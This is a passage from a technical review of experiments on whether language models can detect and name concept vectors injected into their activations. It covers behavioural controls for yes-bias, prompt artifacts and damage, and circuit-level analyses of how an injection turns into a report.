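This also weakens the strict scoring. With the vector still active, a model that says yes for any reason will tend to go on to give the right name, so requiring the name protects less than it seems to against a yes given for a bad reason. Nearly all the evidence that the model noticed its state therefore comes from the yes, which Lindsey thinks requires a further computation about the state, such as whether it fits the context.

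He also asked simpler questions. When he asked "What are you thinking about?", Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept much more often than other models, but he considers this less impressive because an impulse to say the word would be enough to produce that answer. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, the share of yes answers rose from 20% to 42% of 50 trials. Only two replies gave any sign of the injected concept.

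### Telling thoughts from text, and disowning words

An injected vector might make the model misread its input, as if the word "bread" were in the text. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Every model did both correctly far more often than chance. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but their performance fell substantially when he removed the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt.

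So the vector had not overwritten the text. But the question about the model's thoughts tests only identification, because the model is asked for a word when its activations already make "bread" more likely. Lindsey finds the result unsurprising. Middle layers are known to hold information more abstract than the input words, and the two instructions probably cause attention heads to retrieve different parts of that information.

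The experiment with disowned words comes closer to what a model might do without being asked to introspect. Users of Claude can write part of its reply, which developers call a prefill. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Normally it apologised and called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, it apologised less often and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

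Injecting a vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the model was not reacting to just any disturbance. Injecting "bread" after the prefill, while the model was being asked about it, also failed to produce the effect. The model's answer seems to depend on whether the prefilled word fits what it had computed beforehand. The effect was strongest when the vector was injected just over halfway through the network, at an earlier layer than in the main experiment, so Lindsey suspects a separate mechanism.

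Derek Shiller, in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, accepts that the model probably uses its earlier computation but doubts that this is introspection. As with the oddity detector discussed earlier, comparing each word with earlier expectations helps a model predict ordinary text, and reusing those expectations takes less computation than working them out again. The injected vector may simply have led the model to treat bread as a natural next topic. On this reading, the experiment shows that the model uses an earlier state, and it could do that without representing the state as its own intention.

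Lindsey also asked models to think about a concept, such as aquariums, while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in their activations more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. He notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

### Saying yes to get to the concept

Shiller also objects to counting the model's "yes" in the main experiment as a report of its internal state. He compares the experiment to pinching someone to find out whether they feel pain, and counting "ouch" as their report. The pinch causes the word directly, without the person having to think about the pain.

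A concept vector might make the model answer yes in a similar way, by inclining it to mention the concept. Shiller imagines injecting "tomato" while a user asks the model to name its favourite painting. The model might choose Warhol's picture of a tomato soup can. If the user asks about injected thoughts instead, the natural way for the model to mention tomatoes is to claim that it has detected a thought about them.

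Lindsey's failed trials fit this idea. When he injected "poetry" too strongly, the model didn't answer the question and wrote that it found itself drawn to poetry. That sentence leads up to the word rather than simply repeating it.

At Shiller's suggestion, Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no injection. The model could then give its usual answer of no and still talk about the injected concept. If it had been saying yes only to bring up that concept, it should have said yes less often with the new prompt. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original 20%.

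With only fifty trials, the 95% confidence interval around 18% runs from about 10% to 31%, so the true rate could have fallen by half without the experiment detecting it. The random vectors are further evidence against Shiller's explanation, because they sometimes produced a yes even though a random vector has no topic to lead up to. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which traces the circuits involved, also concludes that its findings are hard to reconcile with this kind of pretext.

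Shiller agrees that the altered prompt counts against his explanation, but he is not convinced by Lindsey's. An injection disrupts the model's processing, which might stop it from denying, as it usually does, that anyone has tampered with it. Because the prompt describes injected thoughts, the model may then accept that description of what happened. If so, an injected model should also accept plainly false claims when a prompt suggests them.

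### Detection without the right name

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran both kinds of test on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 further nouns, injected at many layers and strengths. They left out incoherent replies and, unlike Lindsey, scored detection and identification separately. These are the rates by layer, averaged over strengths:

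| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a detection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Claims a detection, worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Names the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Claims a detection on clean trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Lindsey's 20% for Opus 4.1 counts only trials in which the model named the injected concept correctly, so it is fairer to compare it with Qwen's 13.9% than with Qwen's 53.9%. Even with no false alarms in 30 injection-free trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the lowest detection rates in the table are weak evidence that a model noticed the injection.

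When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. It seems to be Qwen's default word, since Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when someone asks it to name a word. That doesn't explain Llama's guesses, because Llama almost never answers "apple" to the same request. But in both models, the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

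Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Their grading makes the wrong guesses look a little more random than they were, because the grader accepted any answer close in meaning to the injected concept, so near misses such as "weather" for "lightning" were not counted as errors. Even so, at least about three-quarters of Qwen's detections at its best layer came with a wrong or vague name. The answers about apples are also hard to reconcile with Shiller's original explanation, because saying yes and then talking about apples does not bring the model closer to talking about the ocean.

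If detection and identification are separate steps, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Lederman and Mahowald first replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the name of the concept, so that it seemed to have said "Bread", for example, for no reason. On trials without an injection, the models still never reported detecting one. On injected trials, the share of correct names rose by up to 17.7 points for Qwen and 9.3 for Llama, while detection rose by at most 11.4 and 7.8. The separation is incomplete because detection also rose, but the result is what one would expect if a model first reaches a yes answer and then searches for a concept to name.

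They next switched the vector off at the end of the user's question, before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed. With injection at layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often, which suggests that the active vector had been producing the word. But at layers 20 to 40 there was no significant drop. Some trace of the concept must have survived from the prompt, so Qwen can name the concept correctly at these layers without the vector being active during the reply.

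When Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept at layer 35, the model's correct guesses also came later in the reply, after about 43 words, while wrong guesses such as "apple" came after about 12. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people get a real signal that something has happened but invent an account of what it was.

### Questions that should get a no

If injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question, then a yes to a question about injected thoughts is not evidence that the model noticed one. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald repeated this test with 20 questions and 15,000 injected trials per model. For each model, the rate of yes answers rose noticeably on only one of the questions that it answered correctly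 without an injection. Qwen said yes 22.7% of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, which may be related to the apples described earlier.

Such questions look nothing like the original prompt, so the researchers also wrote questions that resembled it. In one, they told Qwen that an experimenter would give it the sensation of having hands on half of the trials, and asked whether it had hands it could feel. In another, they said that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials, and asked whether he was doing so now.

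| Question to Qwen during an injection | Answers yes |
|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | About 30% to 60% |
| Do you have hands you can feel? | 29% |
| Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | 16.3% |
| Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | 0.4% |

The figures for hands and the cow come from layer 30 at the highest strength, and the last row averages over all layers and strengths. Under the same conditions, neither false claim ever reached the rate for injected thoughts. But an injection that makes a model affirm the false claim about the cow one time in six has clearly biased it towards yes in prompts of this form. Only the excess above that bias counts as evidence of detection, and it is smaller than the raw detection rate.

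In the most demanding control, Lederman and Mahowald showed the model a transcript of the original conversation and asked whether the other model in it had received an injection. They injected the vector into the model that was answering, which had no evidence about the other one. When the injection was at any of many layers, the model said yes about the other model as often as it did about itself. The detections at those layers therefore look like a bias specific to this kind of prompt. They concentrated their later experiments on layers 20 to 35 of Qwen, where the model said yes about itself much more often than about the other model.

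An earlier version of the paper interpreted this gap as evidence of "direct access", meaning that the model was not inferring the injection. The researchers have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The transcript made the third-person prompt much longer than the original, so they wrote equally long prompts that asked the model about itself. Detection at the early layers fell to about the same level as in the third-person version, so prompt length had produced much of the gap. With a short prompt about another model called "Chat", yes answers became more common but often stayed below the first-person rate. Some gap remains, but it depends on the wording and on a made-up speaker whose role Qwen had never seen in training.

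### A general shift towards yes

Counting answers can also hide a bias. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If these are the only possible answers,

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

Suppose an injection adds 4 to $\Delta$, the log-odds of answering yes, on every question. If a question about injected thoughts starts at −3, the probability of yes rises from 5% to 73%. If "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −10, the probability rises from 0.005% to 0.25%. An experimenter who counts answers will see a large effect on the first question and none on the second, even though the injection shifted $\Delta$ by the same amount on both.

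In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured the scores directly in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept into a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. After subtracting the model's normal preference for no, they could classify 97.3% of the strongest injections at the first layer as detected. But when they asked factual questions under the same injections, the difference $\Delta$ rose by 3.22, compared with 3.19 for the question about injections. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and their average difference was about zero.

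In this model, the apparent detection was entirely a general shift towards answering yes. The 97.3% was also not a rate of yes answers, because the model started at −3.96 and still leaned towards no on average after a rise of 3.19. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same kind of shift in other small open models, but warns that larger ones may differ.

Agastya Sridharan's post *Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison to 14 open models from five families. On average, injections moved the detection question towards yes by only 0.013 more than they moved factual questions, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the gap varied widely between models. It was +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 in one with 32 billion. Introspection would not explain a large negative gap, so wording or some other quirk can evidently move these scores by several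 points, which makes the positive gaps hard to interpret too.

Sridharan proposes that injection makes models less certain, pulling $\Delta$ towards zero. This would move firm answers, whether yes or no, towards the opposite answer. The pattern held across questions, including those whose correct answer was yes, but some models did not follow it. When Sridharan reversed the detection question and asked whether the trial was clean, injections moved some models towards saying it was.

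In another of Sridharan's tests, the experimenter asks whether the model detects a thought about a particular concept, such as oceans, and injects either that concept or a distant one, such as "masquerades". No model moved towards yes significantly more when the injected concept matched the question. Sridharan takes this as evidence that the models do not represent their internal state. It is evidence that they don't recognise the state's content, but Lederman and Mahowald's account predicts the same result, since a model that detects only that something is unusual should answer the same way whichever concept is injected.

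It is still unclear how far this undermines the results for large models. Lederman and Mahowald measured the probability of yes relative to no in the middle layers of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On the factual questions, injections mostly lowered it, the opposite of a general shift towards yes. On the question about injected thoughts, it rose far above its normal level, even on trials where the model went on to answer no. This makes the small-model explanation unlikely for these two models, but the bias in prompts about hands and cows remains.

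For those prompts, we would need to know the starting value of $\Delta$. Lederman and Mahowald report that on clean trials Qwen always answered "no" to the cow question, as it did to the question about injected thoughts. But they sampled replies with a setting that keeps only the most likely options, up to a total probability of 80%. If "no" has a probability of 85%, Qwen will never answer "yes". Qwen could therefore answer "no" every time to both questions even if it was much closer to answering "yes" to one of them. A better control would use false claims for which $\Delta$ starts at the same value as for the real question.

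The prompt can move that starting point. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reported that Llama 3.3 70B detected earlier injections with 75.2% accuracy. When they added a document that encouraged the model to believe in introspection, it reported an injection on 97% of trials without one, and accuracy fell to 37.9%. In reply to Sridharan, they argue that leaving the vector on while the model answers adds noise to the scores. They switch it off beforehand, and the model still picks the injected concept from a list more often than chance, which neither a bias towards yes nor general uncertainty would explain.

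Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Neither task used yes-or-no questions, so a uniform shift towards answering yes cannot explain the results. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers. A vector added in those early layers is close to a change in the words themselves, so the model may have been pointing to the sentence that read strangely. Singh and colleagues raise the same doubt about detection in general.

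Yes-or-no reports can also be no more frequent than in a matched control even when the injected state is clearly affecting the model. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected pain states that changed a model's behaviour and that a probe could still detect at the point where the model formed its answer. Researchers could train the model to name these states without error, but without that training it reported them no more often than matched controls did, apart from a single excess of 2.2 percentage points.

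## Anomaly, damage and timing controls

In a standard injection experiment, anything odd happens only on the injected trials. Even if a model answers yes more often on those trials and has no general bias towards yes, it may be reacting to an oddity in what it seems to have read, to damage from the injection, or to a vector that is still active while it processes the question. Each explanation needs its own control.

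### A prompt that imitates an injection

Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the oddity is in the text. They put eighteen lines such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" before the usual description of the experiment and did not change the activations. They tested five open models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B.

In the two-way version of the task, the model has two possible answers, that a researcher injected a thought or that nobody did. Llama 70B and Qwen3 32B performed roughly as Claude had in Lindsey's experiments, detecting some injections and raising very few false alarms. But they also reported injections after the obsessive prompt. The table shows how often the other three models reported an injection.

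| Model | Clean trial | Real injection | Obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the obsessive prompt as after a real injection. Qwen2.5 72B hardly ever reported an injection, so its results can't support either explanation.

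The two-way task is a little unfair, because a model that notices the strange prompt has no way to say so. In the three-way version, it can also answer that the researcher manipulated the prompt. With Singh and colleagues' main wording, Llama 70B performed near chance and leaned towards "injection", while Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma failed as well. With a more conversational wording, Llama 70B answered as follows:

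| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

If the three kinds of trial are equally common, an answer of "injection" is right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the answers carry some information about the source. But the model named the prompt as the source more often after an injection than after the obsessive prompt itself.

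I don't think poor introspection explains all of this failure. The eighteen lines are visible to the model, and anyone who read them could say that somebody had manipulated the prompt. When Llama answers "nothing", as it does 55% of the time, it is failing to use the text. The injection layer matters too. Singh and colleagues kept the setting at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama 70B was layer 2 of 80. At that layer, a token's vector is still close to a representation of the word itself, so an injection should be unusually hard to tell from a change in the text. Lindsey injected much later, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

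A model could also pass the three-way test with a simple strategy, by checking the prompt for manipulation and answering "injection" whenever something seems odd but the text looks normal. Singh and colleagues concede that a pass would not show meta-representation. They mention another first-order route, in which the model detects some signature that injected vectors leave.

### The wrong source and the right state

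Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply in *Latent Introspection* that a strange prompt also changes a model's activations. A model that attributes an anomaly to an injection may therefore be like the ship's passenger described earlier, who knows that she feels ill but not why.

The reply is fair, and it limits what the obsessive prompt can show. But the reply doesn't show that Gemma has access to its internal state, because Gemma could have learned about the obsession by reading the prompt. An experiment could test this by keeping the eighteen lines and subtracting the sushi vector from the activations. If the model still reported an injected thought just as often, it would probably be relying on the text. If it did so less often, its reports would depend at least partly on the state.

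### Removing the vector before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues address a different problem, that of a vector which stays active while the model answers. They rely on the way transformers store earlier computation. In each layer, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. The key helps to determine how much attention later tokens pay to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. The program keeps both, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. If $x_i$ is the residual stream vector at an earlier position $i$, a single attention head at a later position $t$ receives

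$$\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the attention that position $t$ pays to position $i$, and $W_V$ is a fixed matrix. Ignoring a rescaling step, an injection that adds $\alpha v$ to $x_i$ adds

$$a_{t,i}\, \alpha W_V v$$

to what the later position receives. It also changes the key, and so the attention weights. After the experimenter switches the vector off, it can affect later text only through these stored keys and values.

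The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which has 64 layers. The researchers injected a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a user's message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, and measured the probability of "yes". The transcript is the same with and without the injection, so the model cannot infer the injection from its own words. The control is not quite complete, because the question's tokens attend to the altered positions, which may slightly change how the model reads the question.

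When the model had only an accurate description of the procedure, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explains how earlier states can influence later ones and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, listing the concepts in random order and having it answer with a digit. Nine equally likely concepts carry $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits of uncertainty. The researchers read the answers with a logit lens just before the last layers. The answers removed 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, which is like narrowing nine candidates to about four. With the best of 24 prompts, they removed 1.66 bits, which leaves about three candidates.

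The average hides large differences between concepts. With the document, the lens picked "programming" on 99.7% of trials where it was the injected concept, but also on 43% of all trials. It almost never found "cats" or "bread". Identification was best, at 1.66 bits, on a prompt where yes-or-no detection was at chance. The stored states can evidently hold a concept that the model does not report detecting.

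#### How much is a general shift towards yes?

Under the same injections, the chance of "yes" on factual questions with clear answers changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Such questions can hide a bias toward "yes" because their answers start out so lopsided. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds, and the same shift would raise a 0.001% chance of "yes" only to 0.08%.

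Ambiguous questions such as "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" are a better control. A shift of 4.4 would take a question from 50% to 99%, but these questions moved by at most 8 percentage points. This is evidence against a uniform shift if each question, and not just the average, starts near 50%. A set of confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they moved more than the injection question. Even if we treat all 25.8 points as bias, about 13 of the 39 points remain.

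Random vectors of the same length raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors, so not just any disturbance produces the effect. But the model did at least as well when the prompt wrongly told it that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, which suggests that it could not tell what kind of change they had made. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the injected concept persists and that later processing reads it. They say that none of their results requires second-order monitoring.

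### Matching the damage

Ferrara combined several of these controls in a study of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He gave the models ordinary questions from 12 benchmarks while altering the residual stream at layer 16, then asked them whether their computation had changed. Further tests on three models covered attention heads, individual learned features and other layers. The interventions zeroed, scaled, replaced or added noise to activations, but none added a known concept that a model could name.

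Earlier experiments had compared concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Ferrara argues that this makes the comparison too easy, because a random direction usually disturbs a model less than a meaningful one. The alternative is to match the damage. Let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities without an intervention and $q$ its probabilities with one. Ferrara measures the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

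$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t q_t \log\frac{q_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{p_t + q_t}{2}$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The procedure then adjusts the strength of the random vector until its average divergence equals that of the real intervention. A model that reports both equally often is responding to damage at most.

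Ferrara achieved this match in only one of the eight models, Qwen2.5 7B, where the random vectors produced a divergence of 0.231 against a target of 0.234. In Mistral 7B, they overshot the target by about 40%. In the other six models, Ferrara fixed only the vector's length.

The text-only observer was also weaker than planned. The plan was to use the best of three observers that see only the visible text: an unaltered copy of the model, a stronger model and a trained classifier. The main results use only the unaltered copy. This observer also had only the original prompt to read, because the question about changes came before the model had answered anything. The comparison therefore could not show what a reader might infer from the model's output.

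On some trials, Ferrara also lifted the intervention before asking the question. An initial comparison had only 12 pairs of intervention and sham trials for Qwen and 10 for Mistral in each condition. Detection was at chance even when the intervention was still active, so the comparison could not show whether lifting it reduces detection. The planned test with a real delay did not run, and the test of spontaneous remarks produced no usable pairs.

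#### The null result and an exception

Over 11,216 pairs from Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, the reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007. An equivalence test puts any advantage over chance below 0.0015. That bound depends on dropping replies the scoring program could not read. If Ferrara instead counts them as no evidence of a change, d-prime falls from 0.004 to −0.122, because unreadable replies are more common after an intervention. Neither d-prime value suggests that the models detected the interventions. The smaller samples from the other models showed no consistent effect in either direction, and the tests at other layers and on other components had an AUROC of 0.504.

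The share of readable replies that reported a change shows how this can happen in different ways:

| Model | Intervention | Sham | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.9% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 6.7% | 4.5% | 38.0% |

Qwen nearly always answers no and Mistral nearly always answers yes. GLM's answers do not distinguish the intended intervention from a sham, but it reports a change far more often after a random vector. Its AUROC for random vectors against shams is about 0.67. Ferrara attributes such differences to a response to disturbance in general, which is reasonable, since the vector may have altered how GLM processed the question. Still, GLM's reports do respond to one kind of internal change. The null result covers only the interventions Ferrara chose to score, so it is narrower than the paper's claim that the models cannot introspect.

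The paper also shows that the models' activations contained information about the changes and that the test could detect a model reporting them. The linear probes described earlier, which were 95.8% accurate for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, read the same layer that Ferrara altered. Probes on later layers made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report such changes. With directions it had not seen in training, this copy was right on all 100 interventions and all 100 shams, which gives an AUROC near 1.0.

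The ordinary Qwen answered "no change" on all 94 interventions and all 96 shams with readable replies, but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham. Confidence alone separated the trials with an AUROC of 0.647, a difference that yes-or-no answers would have missed. The fall in confidence could be a first step towards monitoring, but it could also be a direct effect of damage. Measuring Qwen's confidence after damage-matched random vectors would help to distinguish these explanations, though if it fell equally, we would still not know whether anything in the model represented the damage.

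### The leakage share

Stronger interventions usually change a model's text more, so a rising detection rate may only reflect the damage. Ferrara proposes a way to estimate how much. The detection margin is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Let $\bar m$ be the average margin over all the strengths in an experiment, and $m_0$ the margin as the change in the model's output approaches zero. Then $\bar m - m_0$ is the part of the margin that depends on the output changing. As a fraction of the whole, this is the leakage share:

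$$\lambda = \frac{\bar m - m_0}{\bar m} = 1 - \frac{m_0}{\bar m}$$

Take an invented experiment with equal numbers of trials at three strengths:

| Change in output (divergence) | Detection margin |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14 points |
| 0.04 | 20 points |
| 0.06 | 26 points |

The margin falls by 6 points for each step of 0.02, so a straight line reaches 8 points at zero. The average margin is 20 points, and

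$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{8}{20} = 0.6$$

On this estimate, 60% of the detection is leakage. The other 40% would be a candidate for access.

Ferrara does not report a leakage share for the real data because the average margin, which is the share's denominator, was only 0.0014. Raising $m_0$ from 0.001 to 0.003 would change the share from 0.29 to −1.14. Ferrara also meant to include only interventions on components that the model was using for its answer, but had not yet run the check that identifies them.

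I think the estimate has a more basic problem, because Ferrara would find $m_0$ by extrapolating to an intervention of zero strength, which is a sham. The true margin at zero strength must be zero however good the model's access is, so the leakage share would be 1 in every experiment. The 8 points in the example come from assuming that the line stays straight below the weakest intervention. A more useful $m_0$ would come from interventions that clearly change the activations but leave the output almost unchanged. Even then, a vector could push the model directly towards "yes" when it is asked the question but have no effect on ordinary text, and the formula would count this leakage as access.

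### Training a model to notice

Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen follows *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), which trained seven open models to report injected concepts. It used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
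| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model raised a false alarm on clean trials, and the ability generalised to new concepts. It generalised to concept vectors computed in other ways only when they pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa gave all these vectors the same length and measured their cosine similarity to the training vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Detection was at least 89% for methods with a similarity of about 0.8 or higher, 64% at 0.70, and at most 9% below 0.3. A model that had learned to notice changes to its activations in general should have detected more of the dissimilar vectors.

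The training labels probably explain part of this. Fonseca Rivera and Africa included random vectors in training and taught the models to answer that nothing had been injected, which one trained model then did 94% of the time. Ferrara trained Qwen to answer "detected" after random vectors, and it learned to do so perfectly. So training can attach the same report to different signals, depending on what the trainer rewards. These results show that an internal change can lead to a verbal report in these models, but not that this path existed before training, or that the model represents the signal as a fact about its own processing.

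If a model did know about its internal state, we might expect it to use that knowledge for more than reporting the state. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this in models trained to detect injections, by injecting vectors that favour a wrong answer to a factual question. Gemma gave the wrong answer 39.6% of the time after training, compared with 14.1% before, and the other four models also became easier to mislead. These comparisons are hard to interpret because training had badly harmed Gemma, whose score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and because untrained models under strong injections often wrote gibberish instead of the intended wrong answer. Still, there is no sign that detecting an injection helped any of the models correct for it.

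### Why the results differ

Ferrara's null result and the positive results for other models can both be right. The obvious difference is size, since Ferrara tested no model above 15 billion parameters, while Lederman and Mahowald tested models with 235 and 405 billion. But size can't fully explain the results, because Llama 3 70B detected only 1.7% of injected concepts before Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained it, fewer than the 8B version.

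The kind of intervention probably matters more. Zeroing or scaling activations adds no concept, and in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, vectors without a concept had almost no effect on the answers. Prompts matter at least as much. Ferrara told the models to act as careful introspection assistants and to answer only in a fixed data format. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues would also have found almost nothing if they had used only their plainest prompt, but adding one document changed the result in the same model.

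The layer can change the result just as much. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 3 32B, a model whose makers publish versions from every stage of its training. They altered the model's internal state during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The finished base model chose correctly 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it six layers later at the same relative strength. Guessing would give 11.1%. Testing only the later layer would have made the ability look much weaker.

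Rubin and colleagues also show that a successful probe is weak evidence of what the model itself can do. Early in training, a probe on the last token of the prompt identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. Attention carries traces of an injection forward whether or not the model has learned anything. Ferrara's probes therefore unsurprisingly succeeded where the models' reports failed, and the gap does not mean that the models could introspect but were blocked from reporting the result.

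To find out which difference matters most, researchers would have to test Ferrara's interventions and ordinary concept vectors in the same models, at several layers, with and without the document from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

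## Circuits that turn an internal change into a report

Suppose two models each report an injected concept on 40% of injected trials and never on trials without an injection. In one model, the extra activity only lowers the score of the word "no". In the other, it first activates a feature that the model also uses to estimate how reliable its own processing is. Both models give the same answers, so counting answers can't tell them apart. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence about a model's internal organisation, as well as better behavioural tests.

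Some researchers have looked for that evidence by tracing circuits, which are sets of components inside a model that together produce some behaviour. To find a circuit, they change the activity of individual components, or copy it from one run into another, and check whether the output changes.

### A default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces such a circuit in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37, asked the model Lindsey's question about injected thoughts, and scored whether it detected an injection separately from whether it identified the concept.

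To find which layers mattered, the researchers replaced the output of each later feed-forward network, one at a time, with its average output on clean trials. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Copying that layer's output from an injected run into a clean one also made the model report injections significantly more often, which no other component did. Removing whole layers of attention heads made little difference.

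To see what layer 45 and its neighbours were doing, the researchers used transcoders, which are separately trained models that approximate a feed-forward network and break its computation into many simpler features. Some of these features, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no". Gates are most active when nothing is injected and become less active as an injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it.

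When the researchers reset the top 200 gates to their clean values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' injected values into clean runs made the model report injections that had not happened, up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no such effect. The model seems to say yes mainly because the injection weakens its usual "no".

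A single transcoder feature can't compute a response that falls on both sides of zero, so earlier features must do part of the work. The researchers call these evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection grows along that feature's own preferred direction, and each slightly suppresses a gate. Some are specific to a concept, such as features for geological terms that respond to "granite". Others normally respond to interjections and changes of direction in informal text. The whole route looks like this, where $\dashv$ stands for suppression:

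$$\text{injection} \rightarrow \text{evidence carriers} \dashv \text{gates} \rightarrow \text{"no"}$$

The researchers tested the middle step by removing the carriers that feed the most important gate. For six example concepts, this roughly doubled the gate's activity. But removing only the top-ranked carriers barely changed how often the model detected an injection, presumably because many other carriers remained.

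The activity of the most important gate poorly predicts which concepts the model will detect. Its correlation with detection is only −0.228, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Carriers suppressed the gate both for "trees", which the model detected 97% of the time, and for "monuments", which it never detected. The researchers attribute the missed detections to suppression that was too weak.

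Naming the injected concept depends on largely different components from detecting the injection. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%, but removed about three-quarters of the detections. Detection peaked when the concept was injected in the middle layers, while naming kept improving with injections in later layers. These differences provide an internal basis for the split between detection and identification that Lederman and Mahowald found in behaviour.

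### More than one yes-direction

A sceptic could accept all of this and still suspect leakage, in which some concept vectors happen to point partly along a direction that makes the model say yes. The model would then appear to detect those concepts and miss the rest.

To test this, the researchers divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected fairly often and 258 that it usually missed. They took the direction $d$ that runs from the average missed concept to the average detected one, and split each concept vector $v$ into the part along $d$ and the remainder $r$:

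$$v = (v \cdot d)\,d + r$$

They then swapped one part at a time between the two groups. If only the direction $d$ mattered, swapping the part along $d$ would turn detected concepts into missed ones and missed ones into detected ones, while swapping the remainder would have no effect.

| Vector that the researchers injected | Usually detected concepts | Usually missed concepts |
|---|---|---|
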